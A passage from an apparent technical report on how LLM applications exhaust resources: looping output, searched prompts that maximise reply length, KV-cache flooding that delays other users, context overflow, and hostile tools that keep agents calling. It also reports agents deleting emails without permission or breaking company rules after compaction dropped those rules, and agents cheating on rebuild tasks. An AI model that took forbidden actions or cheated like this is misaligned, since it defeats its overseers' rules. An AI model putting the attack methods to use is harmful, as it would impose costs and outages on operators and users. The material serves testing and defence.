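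Tests can also miss problems that build up slowly. Suppose, again with invented numbers, that each session leaves 2 megabytes of history on disk. No single session looks unusual, but 5,000 sessions a day add 10 gigabytes, which fills 200 gigabytes of free space in 20 days. Token costs can build up in the same way. If an agent saves a 50-token note after every session and loads all its notes into each new prompt, then after 1,000 sessions every call carries 50,000 extra tokens. A scanner that starts each test in a fresh session with an empty store will not detect either problem. To find them, the tester can fill the store with a year's worth of synthetic records, then rerun the ordinary baseline tasks.

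Scanners also depend on someone thinking of the right kind of prompt, although researchers have begun to automate that step for testing agents, with tools such as AgentDoS. Scanners are most useful for repeating known tests after every change to an application. They cannot replace the usage records, the second session or the recovery checks.

### What a pass shows

A pass shows that the application stayed within its limits for these inputs, on this version and at this load. A newer model may write longer answers or call tools more often, and a new tool may return ten times as much text. The live configuration may also lack a limit that the test copy has. The OWASP AI Exchange advises running security tests regularly, and at a minimum before deployment. Flooding tests are also worth repeating after a change of model, tool or price.

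How much a pass shows depends on why the application stopped. If the model refused to repeat a word forever, or happened to finish early, the next version may not. The model's behaviour hardly matters if a counter in the program blocked the forty-first call. Testers can separate the two cases by replacing the model with a stub, a few lines of code that always request one more tool call. The program then has to stop the run itself, and the test uses no tokens and gives the same result every time. A pass with the stub is good evidence that the program limits the number of calls made by that route. It doesn't cover other routes, such as retries or sub-agents with their own counters, or show how large or slow each call may be.

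Some engineers object that these tests only find a missing rate limit, which anyone could find by reading the configuration. They are largely right about floods of separate requests. A test may still reveal that the limit applies to each server instead of each user, but the fix is well known and isn't specific to language models.

The objection fails when one request can start many calls. Sauter's sample code for a rate limit allows 100 requests from each internet address every 15 minutes. For the invented packing-list assistant with its 40-call limit working, that permits 4,000 model calls, or $16, per address every 15 minutes. If the call limit failed and every user asked for four levels, the rate limit could work correctly and still permit 15,600 calls, or $62.40, in the same period, which is about $6,000 a day from one address.

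The answers may also look right. *OTora*, a 2026 paper on attacks against agents, describes a class of attack that makes the agent reason longer or use more tools while leaving its answer correct, so the user gets a good answer slowly. A limit on tokens or money per user would catch much of this, so the objection's advice to check what unit a limit counts in is good.

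## Experiments on models that do not stop writing

Researchers have also tested models without the program that normally surrounds them. *LoopGuard* (Xu, Wu and colleagues, 2026) came closest to testing a pure recursive instruction. Its test set, LoopBench-RI, has 200 prompts averaging 5,376 tokens. Each prompt contains a long story and an instruction to draft an interpretation of it, correct the draft, expand it and repeat. One or two finished rounds follow, and the prompt breaks off at the heading of the next draft, so the model has to continue from there.

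When a prompt asks for endless text, a long output is not in itself a fault. Xu and colleagues counted an output as a loop only if it reached at least 2,480 of the 2,500 tokens allowed, no more than a fifth of its tokens were distinct, and a compression program could shrink it to 12% of its size or less. These criteria exclude outputs that keep adding new interpretations until they reach the limit.

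Xu and colleagues tested two small models, Qwen3-1.7B and Llama3.2-1B. With an ordinary KV cache, 93.5% of the Qwen runs and 94.7% of the Llama runs ended in loops. The Llama figure is slightly odd because there were 200 prompts, each worth half a percentage point, and they report that repeated runs gave identical outputs, so 94.7% should not be possible. A companion set of 300 prompts asked for strictly formatted lists of names from messy transcripts, without any instruction to repeat. Both models looped every time, so a recursive instruction is evidently not necessary to make models this small loop.

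Larger models went longer before looping, but Xu and colleagues give loop rates only for the two small ones. They also made the models choose the most likely token at every step, which encourages repetition. The rates are therefore weak evidence of how often current commercial models loop.

### Why repetition sustains itself

To choose each token, a model gives different weights to the tokens before it, which is called attention. Many units, called heads, do this in parallel. Xu and colleagues found that in looping runs, some heads put most of their weight on a short stretch at the end of the text.

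Suppose the last twelve tokens repeat the twelve before them. In these models, the attention weight on an earlier token depends on its content and on how far back it is. After another repetition, the content and distances are almost the same, so the model computes almost the same weights and is likely to write the same next token. Each repetition also adds another copy to the KV cache. This explains why a loop continues but not why it begins, and Xu and colleagues only sketch the last step of the mathematics.

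Some serving systems save memory by discarding the cached tokens that have received the least attention. In a loop, the repeated tokens receive the most attention, so the system keeps them and discards the varied text. With H2O, a policy of this kind, loop rates rose to 99.8% for Qwen and 100% for Llama. Nearly every run already looped with the full cache, so the rise was small and discarding tokens cannot be the main cause of the looping.

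LoopGuard, the countermeasure, monitors the last 256 tokens for falling variety and unusually high confidence. If these signs persist, it removes the repeated tail from the cache and keeps the first 32 tokens, a sparse sample of the older text and part of the recent text. It usually acted three to five times per run, mostly between 800 and 1,300 tokens. Loop rates on LoopBench-RI fell to 2.7% for Qwen and 2.3% for Llama. The timing of the pruning mattered a great deal. In a separate comparison, 79.8% of runs looped with a version that pruned the cache throughout, compared with 1.3% with the full version.

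Pruning may have achieved part of this success by removing most of the instruction to repeat. Xu and colleagues describe the prompts as a story followed by that instruction, so the 32 protected tokens probably come from the opening of the story. A model that no longer has the instruction would be more likely to finish normally.

Xu and colleagues also tested whether LoopGuard harmed question answering. It scored 53.6, against 50.5 for the full cache. But the answers in such tests are usually only a few words long, and LoopGuard cannot act during the first 64 tokens. A long table with many similar rows would be a harder test. Only teams that run their own models could use LoopGuard, because it has to alter the KV cache.

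### Loops in written reasoning

Reasoning models can also loop in the working they write out before they answer. *RECUR* (Wang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) proposes a measure of this tendency called recursive entropy. Entropy here means uncertainty about the next token. It is zero when only one token is possible and grows as more tokens become about equally likely. Recursive entropy is high when the model gave a high probability to the token it just wrote and that token leaves little doubt about the next one.

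For a token x that follows the text X, the formula is

R(x | X) = p(x | X) / H(X, x),

where p(x | X) is the probability of x, and H(X, x) is the entropy of the model's prediction for the token after x. The entropy is

H = −Σ p(u) log p(u),

summed over the likeliest next tokens u, with their probabilities rescaled to add up to 1. (*RECUR* prints this formula without the minus sign, which would make the entropy negative.)

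Suppose a model writes a token that had a probability of 0.9. If ten tokens are equally likely to come next, H is 2.30 and recursive entropy is 0.39. If instead one token has a probability of 0.95 and another has 0.05, H is 0.20 and recursive entropy is 4.5. The name is confusing because recursive entropy rises as entropy falls.

Wang and colleagues took 20 school arithmetic questions and rewrote them to deny the right answer or assert a wrong one, which made models check their work over and over. They then steered the reasoning towards tokens with high recursive entropy. On three open models, 20 of the 60 attempts ended in a loop. Without steering, the rewritten questions produced no loops.

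This is good evidence that steering by recursive entropy can produce loops, but weaker evidence that recursive entropy can predict them. It fell during ordinary reasoning and rose on the way to a loop, but Wang and colleagues had picked the tokens leading to the loop for their high recursive entropy, so the rise is not surprising. Loops that arose without steering would be a better test.

They also condensed the looping text into prompts of about 1,000 tokens, which they could send to any model. The table shows how many reasoning tokens the models generated. All the models date from 2024 and 2025.

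| Model | Average, original questions | Average, RECUR prompts | Longest run, RECUR prompts |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Llama-8B | 616 | 5,884 | 15,674 |
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-14B | 521 | 6,089 | 14,834 |
| QwQ-32B | 1,796 | 7,745 | 15,537 |
| DeepSeek-V3.2 | 553 | 5,306 | 10,999 |
| OpenAI o1 (high effort) | 649 | 6,552 | 21,549 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 752 | 4,461 | 64,440 |
| Grok 4 Fast | 417 | 3,226 | 8,639 |

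The first three models had a context limit of about 16,000 tokens, and their longest runs came close to it. Wang and colleagues set no limit for the others. In the run on Gemini 2.5 Flash that reached 64,000 tokens, the server returned no reasoning text.

The Qwen model had the largest average increase, nearly twelvefold, in runs where it always chose the most likely token. With the random variation that many chat services use, its average output for the same prompts fell from 6,089 tokens to 1,412, less than three times the average for the original questions.

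### Revising an answer with no new information

LoopBench-RI requests all its rounds of correction in one call. A program can also run them as separate calls, each time sending the model its last answer with a request for a better one. In *The Mirror Loop*, DeVilling (2025) ran 144 such sequences of ten rounds each, with tasks in arithmetic, code, explanation and reflection. The models were GPT-4o mini, Claude 3 Haiku and Gemini 2.0 Flash, all inexpensive and from 2024.

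The answers stayed about the same length, but successive versions differed less and less. On a scale where 0 means two versions are identical, the average difference fell from 0.193 in the first two rounds to 0.087 in rounds six and seven. Accuracy on the arithmetic and code tasks stayed level or fell slightly. In half the sequences, DeVilling added an outside check at the third round, such as a single calculation. The change at round four was then 28% larger than at round two.

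DeVilling interprets this as a structural limit on self-correction, but three small models are weak evidence for that. The difference can also shrink because the answer is finished, and the models were instructed to add no new information.

Ten rounds cost at least ten times as much as one, and on tasks with a checkable answer the extra rounds did not improve accuracy. No single answer was unusually long, so the program needs a limit on the number of rounds, or a rule that stops it when successive versions barely differ. DeVilling suggests such a rule but had not yet measured how often it would stop a sequence wrongly.

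### Ordinary requests for too much text

Plain requests can produce long output without a loop or any special skill in writing prompts. In *BenchOverflow*, Feiglin, Hutnik and Lapid (2026) sent nine types of plain request to nine models, including GPT-5, Gemini 2.5 Flash and Claude Sonnet, with output capped at 5,000 tokens. Each type had 100 prompts, and each model answered every prompt four times. One type, "recursive details", resembles the packing list. An example asks for 20 literary works with three detailed interpretations of each. Another type asks for text that never ends.

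Answers reached the cap most often when the prompt requested an extreme length, such as 1,200 trivia questions, or text that takes many tokens to write, such as the numbers from 1 to 10,000 in words. Requests for recursive details and endless text also produced many long answers, but fewer of them reached the cap.

Seven of the nine models refused at most 5.3% of the recursive requests, while Gemma-2-9B refused 24.3% and Qwen-3-4B refused 22%. For some types of request, several models refused and then still wrote almost to the cap.

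Feiglin and colleagues call all this "overflow" and treat it as a failure of the model, which is sometimes unfair. Sixty detailed interpretations could easily take 5,000 tokens, and a model that writes them has done what the user asked. The benchmark is more useful as a measure of how readily a model uses up whatever output limit the developer sets.

The researchers also tried adding a sentence that asks for a concise answer. It shortened most types of output, but it could also make answers less correct. On ordinary questions, Gemini 2.5 Flash's average answer fell from 647 tokens to 51, and the share that another model judged fully correct fell from 93.2% to 54.8%. GPT-5's answers shrank only from 1,933 tokens to 1,365, with no loss of correctness.

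### Searching for the longest answer

A program can search for prompts that produce longer replies than these plain requests do. *ThinkTrap* (Li, Wang and colleagues, 2025) presents one that treats the model as a black box, using only the prompts and replies. It tries prompts of 20 tokens, scores each by the length of the reply, and uses the best ones to generate the next batch.

In June and July 2025, Li and colleagues ran the search on eight models, including Gemini 2.5 Pro and DeepSeek R1, through a commercial routing service that capped replies at 4,096 tokens. Searches using 10,000 to 100,000 tokens were enough to find prompts whose replies reached the cap, and cost 2 to 44 cents in the examples they priced.

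These trials measured only the length of the replies. Li and colleagues list a price of $10 per million output tokens for Gemini 2.5 Pro, so a reply of 4,096 tokens costs about 4 cents. They kept their use of commercial services within normal limits and did not test whether any service slowed down. Their abstract is easy to misread because it describes the commercial tests and then reports a fall in throughput that happened on their own hardware.

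The prompts did not transfer well. Prompts found for one 8-billion-parameter model mostly drew fewer than 800 tokens from unrelated models, although they worked better on models trained on the same data from DeepSeek R1. A tester who reuses a fixed list of such prompts after changing models may therefore see short outputs even if other prompts would make the new model run on.

### What other users notice

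A long answer takes up the user's time and money, but whether it delays other users depends on the serving system. Most modern systems use continuous batching, where the GPU works on many requests at once and the system can add or remove requests after every token. A short request can therefore start and finish while a long one is still running.

This works well until the KV cache fills up. New requests then wait in a queue. If the first in line needs more memory than is free, smaller requests behind it may have to wait too. The running requests keep growing, so the system may have to interrupt one to let the rest continue. It can copy the interrupted request's cached results to the host's RAM and bring them back later, or discard them and recompute them, which uses GPU time without producing new text.

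Wang, Fan and colleagues (2026), in *Rethinking Latency Denial-of-Service*, measured the delays on vLLM, an open-source serving program. As long as the server had free memory, ordinary users waited hardly any longer for their first token, even when half to three quarters of the requests were designed to produce endless output. The time between tokens rose by about 7%. According to their mathematical model, the delays were small because the average extra wait is at most the time the system needs to read the hostile prompt, divided by the number of requests it handles at once. If reading takes 0.8 seconds and the system handles 16 requests at once, the limit is 0.05 seconds, regardless of the reply's length.

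The delays were far worse when hostile requests kept the cache full. In the most severe tests, the average wait for a first token rose from 0.15 seconds to 36 seconds on Qwen3-8B, and from 0.13 seconds to 104.5 seconds on Gemma 3 12B. Each test ran on a single GPU with 48 gigabytes of memory, and the hostile requests would have cost less than 50 cents. In tests with recorded traffic, this cost was 40% lower at busy times, because ordinary requests had already taken up part of the cache. Waits were much shorter with four GPUs than with two, and eight GPUs prevented the problem at the load tested.

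Wang, Fan and colleagues conclude that older attacks, which only lengthen outputs, are largely ineffective against modern systems, but their own results are less clear-cut. On an 8-billion-parameter DeepSeek model, one older attack raised the average wait from 0.08 seconds to 13.29 seconds, while another raised it only to 0.10. The first filled the cache often enough to cause 773 interruptions, and the second caused none. Long outputs therefore delayed other users only when they used up the memory.

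Wang, Zhang and colleagues tested the same bottleneck by loading one 80-gigabyte GPU with as many requests as would fit. Running the 8-billion-parameter Llama model, the GPU held 467 ordinary questions but only 58 RECUR prompts. Throughput fell from 7,327 tokens a second to 676. The RECUR test used only hostile requests, so it does not show how a few of them would affect a shared GPU.

The server test in *ThinkTrap* (Li, Wang and colleagues, 2026) used a much lighter load. According to the slides for the conference talk, 5 to 10 of the paper's prompts a minute cut a self-hosted service's throughput to about 1% and made the wait for the first token up to 100 times as long. It is unclear which server produced these figures. The paper's introduction mentions one with 16 Ascend processors, but the detailed test ran on four RTX 2080 Ti GPUs, a consumer model from 2018, with a cap of 32,768 tokens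 per reply. The GPU server ran out of memory after about 80 prompts, and many requests failed.

In a further test on newer hardware, Li and colleagues tried two defences. The first stopped replies that repeated the same phrases, but this only delayed the collapse because the replies kept making the same points in different words. LoopGuard would probably miss such replies too, as Xu and colleagues acknowledge that varied wording may not trigger it. The second defence, a scheduler that made each request give way to others after 1,024 tokens, kept the service running but slowed legitimate long answers.

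### Two older findings

Automatic searches for such prompts go back at least to AutoDoS, introduced in *Crabs* (2024), a paper the Association for Computational Linguistics published in 2025. Its developers tested AutoDoS on 11 models and used a simulated server to measure the effect on other users. Feiglin and colleagues cite a reported latency increase of more than 250 times. *Crabs* found no clear defence, but the scheduler in the ThinkTrap test has since withstood a similar attack from a single user.

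Wang, Zhang and colleagues later tried AutoDoS prompts on newer reasoning models. On DeepSeek-V3.2 the reasoning averaged 558 tokens, almost the same as the 553 for ordinary questions, and on Grok 4 Fast it was shorter than usual. These figures count only the reasoning, and AutoDoS mainly lengthens the answer that follows, so it may still work on these models.

In the best-known experiment on endless repetition, researchers in 2023 asked ChatGPT to repeat a single word forever. It did so at first, then almost always switched to other text, which sometimes included passages from its training data. According to *Between Randomness and Arbitrariness* (2024), this prompt released training data 150 times as often as normal use did.

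The original paper, *Scalable Extraction of Training Data from (Production) Language Models* (2023), examined how many times a model would repeat a word before breaking off. GPT-3.5 Turbo Instruct was almost certain to break off after a few hundred repetitions of a single-token word, but it could repeat words of two or three tokens thousands of times. One possible reason is that a repeated token resembles the marker that separates documents in the training data, after which an unrelated text normally begins. A few hundred tokens use almost no resources, so a test that recorded only resource use would have missed the leak of training data.

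Newer models still comply with most requests for endless text. The nine that Feiglin and colleagues tested in BenchOverflow refused such requests at most 10% of the time. They measured output length but did not look for leaked data, so their results do not show whether repetition still causes leaks. Models can also write much more than they could in 2023. Li and colleagues could not make Llama 2, a 2023 model, keep writing, and they attribute this to its inability to write long answers. They succeeded with Llama 3.2.

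### Whether output caps are enough

Most of the runaway replies in these experiments ended at an output cap, usually after a few thousand tokens that cost a few cents at most. A low cap and a limit on requests per user probably solve the problem for an application that makes one call per request to a rented model. Wang, Fan and colleagues also accept that strict caps weaken their attack, because each request can hold less memory.

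ThinkTrap's poor results with token caps reflect the server it tested more than the caps themselves. On the server with RTX GPUs, a cap of 1,024 tokens made almost no difference and a cap of 256 still left the service slow. Only a cap of 128 kept it stable, and Li and colleagues consider that too short for real use. But ten replies a minute of 256 tokens each come to only 43 tokens a second. In the RECUR test, one modern GPU served what appears to be the same model at 7,327 tokens a second. A server that cannot keep up with 43 would probably struggle with ten ordinary questions a minute.

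Hidden reasoning is a more serious problem because it usually counts towards the cap and its length varies widely. In BenchOverflow, GPT-5 used an average of 1,933 tokens on ordinary questions, probably including reasoning, with a standard deviation of 1,066. A cap of 2,000 would cut off many legitimate answers, some before the user saw any text, and the operator would still pay for the reasoning. A cap of 10,000 would avoid most of these failures, but a runaway call could then cost about five times as much as a normal one. A separate budget for reasoning can ease this trade-off. Limiting only the visible text would not protect the operator, as the 64,000-token run on Gemini 2.5 Flash shows.

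Even with a cap of 1,024 tokens per call, ten calls a minute can produce 14.7 million output tokens a day, which would cost about $147 at $10 per million. For teams with their own GPUs, simultaneous calls can also fill the KV cache. Wang, Fan and colleagues point out that limiting how much of the cache each customer can hold would stop any one customer from filling it. The limit has to apply to the customer rather than the account, since an attacker can open several accounts.

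## Experiments on a full context window

Even when an application caps the model's output, documents, tool results and earlier messages can accumulate in the context window until the next input no longer fits. The application can then return an error, drop the oldest text, drop text from the middle, or compact the conversation.

### What current systems do

By default, Anthropic and OpenAI both return an error when the input alone exceeds the context window. Anthropic's *Context windows* says that Claude models since version 4.5 accept input that fits but leaves too little room for the answer. They write until the window is full, then return a special stop reason. If the program ignores that reason, the user may mistake a partial answer for a complete one.

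Short messages can trigger the error too. In *Responses API*, a thread on OpenAI's developer forum, a developer reports frequent overflow errors from an application whose users mostly typed brief chat messages. The developer suspected the stored history or the file search, both of which OpenAI handles.

OpenAI also offers automatic truncation, which drops items from the beginning of the conversation according to OpenAI's *Module*, a reference page for one of its programming libraries. OpenAI's *Class Response.Truncation*, an older page for another library, describes the same setting as dropping items from the middle. A developer who relied on the older description and put the most important instruction at the beginning could now lose that instruction before any other.

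Truncation may also start well below the documented limit. In *Ultra Aggressive Truncation Behavior*, another forum thread, a participant sent GPT-5.2 a single message of 136,958 tokens with automatic truncation on. Only 72,002 tokens remained, although the model accepts far more. When the participant split a text of almost the same length into two messages, nothing was cut. Testers should compare the token count they sent with the count in the usage record.

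*Context Compaction Theory* (2026) describes compaction in Codex, OpenAI's coding agent. When the conversation passes a set length, Codex sends all of it to the model with a fixed request for a summary, then replaces the history with that summary. *Benchmarks Are Surprisingly Compaction-Friendly* (Salle, Bhatnagar and colleagues, 2026) notes that most popular agents do much the same, usually when the context window is 90–95% full.

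Compaction has to happen before the window overflows, because the model must read the conversation to summarize it. OpenAI tells developers that anything they send to its separate compaction service must still fit in the window. Suppose an agent has a window of 200,000 tokens and compacts at 190,000. If it has used 189,000 and a tool returns 15,000 more, the conversation may already be too long to compact.

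Some agents also delete old tool results, which are often the bulkiest part of the history. OpenCode, an open-source coding agent, does this in addition to summarizing. Anthropic's *Context editing* describes a similar option, which leaves the user's messages unchanged.

### How each choice can lose an instruction

Suppose a travel assistant has room for 7,000 tokens of input, and the conversation so far fills it exactly.

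| Message | Content | Tokens |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | User asks for a hotel in Lisbon and says not to book until they confirm | 50 |
| 2 | Search results | 3,000 |
| 3 | Assistant's shortlist | 500 |
| 4 | User adds that the hotel must have step-free access | 50 |
| 5 | New search results | 2,900 |
| 6 | Assistant's new shortlist | 500 |

The user now pastes in a 500-token review of one hotel and asks what comes next. The program has to free 500 tokens.

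| Choice | What goes | What the user may lose |
|---|---|---|
| Return an error | Nothing | Both instructions, if the user starts again and forgets to repeat them |
| Drop the oldest | Messages 1 and 2 | The rule against booking |
| Drop the middle | Messages 3 and 4 | The need for step-free access |
| Compact | All six messages, replaced by a short summary | Anything the summary leaves out |

The summary might read: "User wants a step-free hotel in Lisbon. Hotel B is the best match. Next step: complete the booking." It describes the task well, but the assistant may now book without asking the user.

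The program can prevent this by keeping fixed instructions outside the part that it shortens. They usually go in the system prompt, the text the program sends at the start of every call. The rule against booking would take up perhaps 20 tokens per call and remain in the context under all four choices. However, the developer can only include rules that are known in advance. If a user states a rule during the conversation, the program has to recognize it and copy it into the system prompt.

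### Rules that disappear in compaction

Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2026) tested a similar case in *Lost in Context Compaction*. They asked an agent running on the open model gpt-oss-120b to suggest emails to delete, but to wait for permission before acting. Once the conversation passed 100,000 tokens, the program compacted it, and a scripted message asked the agent to continue but did not give it permission to act.

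The agent deleted emails in 30 of 100 sessions, always after compaction. The rule survived in 25 of the 100 summaries. The agent broke it in 2 of those 25 sessions (8%), compared with 28 of the other 75 (37%). Repeating the rule straight after compaction reduced the number of sessions with deletions to 13. Some deletions may have remained because a summary can also change the task. In one session, the summary had turned a request for suggestions into a plan to delete.

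*Governance Decay* (Chen, 2026) tested seven models on nine rules, such as a ban on emailing anyone outside the company. No model broke a rule that was still in its context. After compaction, the models broke the rules in 30% of runs, with rates ranging from 0% for GLM-5.1 to 59% for DeepSeek-V4-Flash and Kimi-K2.5. When given no rule at all, they took the prohibited actions in 47% of runs, so compaction undid nearly two thirds of the rules' effect. After compaction, models most often broke company rules that they could not have guessed. They mostly still refused requests that they would have refused without a rule, such as disclosing a customer's social security number.

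Chen also gave some agents summaries written by other models. GLM-5.1 broke 7% of the company rules with its own summaries and 53% with DeepSeek's. A team that switches to a cheaper model for summaries should therefore repeat its tests, even if the main model stays the same.

Chen's summaries were very short, which probably makes the problem look worse than it usually is. When the limit rose from 15 words to 300, the share of rules kept in the summaries rose from 23% to 88%, and violations fell from 28% to 7%.

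Estimates of how often rules are lost differ widely. Wang and colleagues inserted rules into conversations of 100,000 to 220,000 tokens, and the compaction methods they tested kept only 17% of the rules on average. That average includes a method that keeps just the last five turns, which loses almost any early rule by design. The conversations in the chat scenario were also artificial. Each was made by joining about 128 separate conversations, and a summarizer might reasonably treat a rule from the first as out of date. But even with 126 rules that people had written in real software projects, no method kept more than 28.6%.

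Salle and colleagues found much better results in 44 real sessions with Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, where the summaries kept 81% of 269 user instructions. The results were better partly because Salle and colleagues counted descriptions of what to build, and the summaries lost only 6% of those. The summaries lost 36% of instructions about how to work and 37% of those about what to leave alone, which are closer to the rules that Wang and colleagues studied. Stronger models and more coherent conversations may explain the rest of the difference.

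Losses can also build up. In another test by Salle and colleagues, agents had to rebuild a program from scratch under three rules against cheating, one of which banned internet access. On average, the first summary left out about one of the three rules and the tenth about two, although the summary instructions explicitly called for constraints. The averages for later summaries come only from runs that compacted often, so the mix of models may account for some of the rise. Claude Opus 4.6 left out an average of 0.5 rules per summary, and GPT-5.3-Codex left out 2.7. Agents started cheating before the first compaction, so the missing rules did not explain why they started.

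Meanwhile, Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.4 scored about as well on their tasks when the program compacted at 160,000 tokens as at 380,000. The older GPT-5.3-Codex did worse with early compaction on one of three benchmarks, scoring 0.38 instead of about 0.60 at reproducing research papers. These tests covered only a few tasks, with two runs per setting. Salle and colleagues suggest that scores held up because the agents could reread their work on disk, whereas the rules existed only in the conversation. A tester who checks only whether the agent finishes its task would miss the loss of the rules.

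Moving the rules out of the compacted text worked well in the experiments. When Chen put the same company rules in a system prompt that the program preserved, compaction caused no extra violations. When the rules were in an ordinary user message, compaction raised violations by 50 percentage points. Copying the rules back after every compaction also brought violations down to zero and added about 47 tokens. Keeping the first turn and the most recent ones worked equally well, but only because the rule was in the first turn. This method would not have protected the step-free requirement in the Lisbon example.

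Wang and colleagues had a small model read each user message and copy any rules stated during the conversation into a separate list. The list captured 90–95% of the rules, and models followed the rules in 93–96% of the follow-up questions. This is a large improvement, but it is not enough for a rule against deleting a database, which the program should also enforce with a permission check.

Agent frameworks differ in what they keep when the context window fills. According to Chen, Microsoft's Agent Framework preserves system messages during compaction, but this does not cover rules in user messages or stored memory. A component of AutoGen, another Microsoft framework, keeps only the most recent messages. When Chen tested it with DeepSeek-V4-Flash, it dropped the early rule, and the agent broke that rule in all 20 runs.

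A tester can check an application by stating a rule early, filling the conversation until the application compacts it, and then using a dummy tool to request something the rule forbids. Reading the summary also helps if it is available. OpenAI encrypts its summaries, so a team that uses its compaction can judge only by what the agent does. The test should continue through several compactions, because violations in Chen's experiments rose from 0% to 78% over four rounds.

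### Quality can fall before the window is full

Even when the input fits in the context window, more text can make answers worse. Anthropic warns developers that accuracy and recall decline as the number of tokens grows, an effect known as context rot. Two possible causes are that irrelevant text distracts the model and that the model fails to find the right passage. *Context Length Alone Hurts LLM Performance Despite Perfect Retrieval* (2025) tested whether length also does harm on its own. Across five models and four tasks, performance could fall with longer input even when the model could retrieve everything relevant and the researchers had removed all distractions. Shortening the context helped, but the method depended on the model finding the relevant parts first, which is harder in real work.

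The decline starts earlier on some tasks than on others. In *Recursive Language Models*, Zhang, Kraska and Khattab (2025) gave GPT-5, which had a limit of 272,000 tokens, inputs of about 8,000 to 1 million tokens. GPT-5 did well at finding one phrase in a mass of unrelated text. On OOLONG, where the model has to classify almost every line and combine the results, it scored 44 out of 100 at 131,000 tokens, about half its limit. On OOLONG-Pairs, a harder version where the answer depends on pairs of entries, it scored 0.1 at 32,000 tokens. Newer models may do better, but testers should note that hiding one fact in filler text tests only the easiest of these tasks.

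Salle and colleagues found that compacting at 160,000 tokens did not produce better scores than compacting at 380,000, as it should have if long contexts had greatly harmed Claude Opus 4.6 or GPT-5.4. The benefit of a shorter context may have offset the harm from more frequent compaction, or these tasks may not require the model to use much old text at once.

### Keeping long input outside the window

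Zhang and colleagues propose using recursion to avoid the problem. Their recursive language model (RLM) is a program around an ordinary model. It stores the user's input as a variable in a Python session and gives the model only the input's length, its opening, and instructions for accessing it. The model writes code to search the input or cut it into pieces. The code can send each piece to a new model call with a question and save the answers in other variables. Only a short extract of what the code prints returns to the main conversation, so the window fills slowly. The run ends when the model puts its final answer in a reserved variable.

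With 10 million tokens of documents, for example, the model might write a loop that splits them into 100 equal pieces, uses a separate call to extract the relevant facts from each, and then combines the 100 replies. No call has to read more than 100,000 tokens of documents.

The table compares GPT-5 alone, an agent that repeatedly compacts what it has read, and an RLM whose sub-calls could not start further calls. Scores are out of 100, with average costs in brackets.

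| Task | Input tokens | GPT-5 alone | Compaction | RLM |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Questions about a body of code | 23,000–4.2 million | 24.0 | 58.0 ($1.31) | 62.0 ($0.11) |
| Research across 1,000 documents | 6–11 million | 0.0 | 70.5 ($0.57) | 91.3 ($0.99) |
| OOLONG | 131,000 | 44.0 | 46.0 ($0.13) | 56.0 ($0.43) |
| OOLONG-Pairs | 32,000 | 0.1 | 0.1 ($0.13) | 58.0 ($0.33) |

The comparison is somewhat unfair to compaction. To save money, Zhang and colleagues used GPT-5-nano, a much smaller model, to write the summaries, while the RLM used the stronger GPT-5-mini for its sub-calls. They did not report this substitution for a second set of tests with the open model Qwen3-Coder. In those tests, the RLM led by only 4 to 7 points on the first three tasks, but by 23 on OOLONG-Pairs.

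Much of the benefit comes from keeping the input outside the window, even without recursion. OpenCode scored 94 on the research task when the documents were in a searchable file, slightly more than the RLM. But it scored only 4.8 on OOLONG-Pairs. Sub-calls helped most when nearly every line of the input mattered. Without them, the GPT-5 RLM's score fell from 56 to 36 on OOLONG and from 58 to 44 on OOLONG-Pairs.

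An RLM can itself become expensive. The median run cost less than a plain GPT-5 call, but the average was higher because a few runs had difficulty and went on for a long time. Limiting the depth of recursion does not limit the number of calls, since one loop can start thousands. Code that asked a separate question about every pair among 1,000 entries would make 499,500 calls. As with other branching agents, the call limit therefore has to cover the whole tree. Zhang and colleagues leave the problem of rapidly growing sub-call costs to future work. They also found that greater depth sometimes made results worse.

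### What a larger window changes

For many tasks, a larger window solves the overflow problem. When Salle and colleagues set the compaction threshold at 380,000 tokens, Claude Opus 4.6 and the two GPT models averaged only 0.7 to 2 compactions per run. With a window of 1 million tokens and the usual threshold of 90–95%, such runs would rarely compact, so their rules would stay in context.

A runaway agent will still reach the limit of a larger window, and it will spend more before it does. The earlier example agent, which adds 2,000 tokens per step, would fill a 200,000-token window after about 100 calls. On Claude Opus 5.5, the input would cost $40 without caching. Filling a 1-million-token window would cost $1,000, or 25 times as much for a window five times as large.

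In October 2025, Anthropic charged twice as much per input token and one and a half times as much per output token for requests of more than 200,000 tokens, according to its *Understanding the context window*. Most of its current models have no such surcharge, so long requests are cheaper, but developers have less financial reason to keep them short.

Part of the advertised window may be unavailable for input. Wang and colleagues repeatedly got errors when they sent 320,000 tokens to GPT-5.4-mini, which has a window of 400,000. A participant in the truncation thread says that GPT-5 models reserve 128,000 of those 400,000 tokens for output, leaving 272,000 for input, which would explain the errors.

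When a large window does fill up, compaction may also lose more. Wang and colleagues found that summaries kept up to about 90% of rules from conversations of 10,000 tokens, but fewer as the conversations grew to 100,000. This trend may not continue to 1 million tokens, and checking would be expensive. Their tests of GPT-5.4-mini at 220,000 tokens alone cost about $800.

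## Experiments on agents caught in tool loops

An agent that keeps calling tools can run up a large bill even if no single call reaches its output cap or fills the context window. Researchers have started such loops on purpose, usually with a tool whose replies keep suggesting more work, but loops have also started without an attacker.

### One loop, call by call

Zhang, Xia and colleagues illustrate the mechanism with a document search. A user asks an agent to find a report on a data breach. The search tool returns 200 partial matches and a note that the results continue on page 2. The agent's program adds this output to the history, and the model reads the longer history, then requests page 2.

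The table continues the example with invented numbers. The first prompt has 1,500 tokens, and each search adds 800.

| Call | Latest tool result | What the model does | Tokens read | Running total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | None yet | Requests page 1 | 1,500 | 1,500 |
| 2 | Partial matches, continued on page 2 | Requests page 2 | 2,300 | 3,800 |
| 3 | Partial matches, continued on page 3 | Requests page 3 | 3,100 | 6,900 |
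| 4 | A title that looks close, continued on page 4 | Requests page 4 | 3,900 | 10,800 |
| … | … | … | … | … |
| 20 | The report, on page 19 | Answers | 16,700 | 182,000 |

Each tool call is reasonable given the context, because the task is unfinished and the latest result provides another place to look. The context doesn't include the cost of another call unless a developer adds it, so nothing there discourages another search. Zhang, Xia and colleagues call this local cost blindness.

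Nobody else necessarily adds up the total cost either. The search server records the pages it sent, but not what the model costs. The model's provider counts the tokens in every call, but can't judge whether page 12 was worth reading. Only the agent's own program has the task, the usage figures and control over the next call, and it adds up the cost only if a developer has programmed it to.

A hostile tool can keep an agent looping by returning plausible results with a reason to continue, without access to the user's account or the model. But a legitimate search can leave exactly the same record, because the report the agent is looking for may really be on page 19.

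### Tools that delay the right answer

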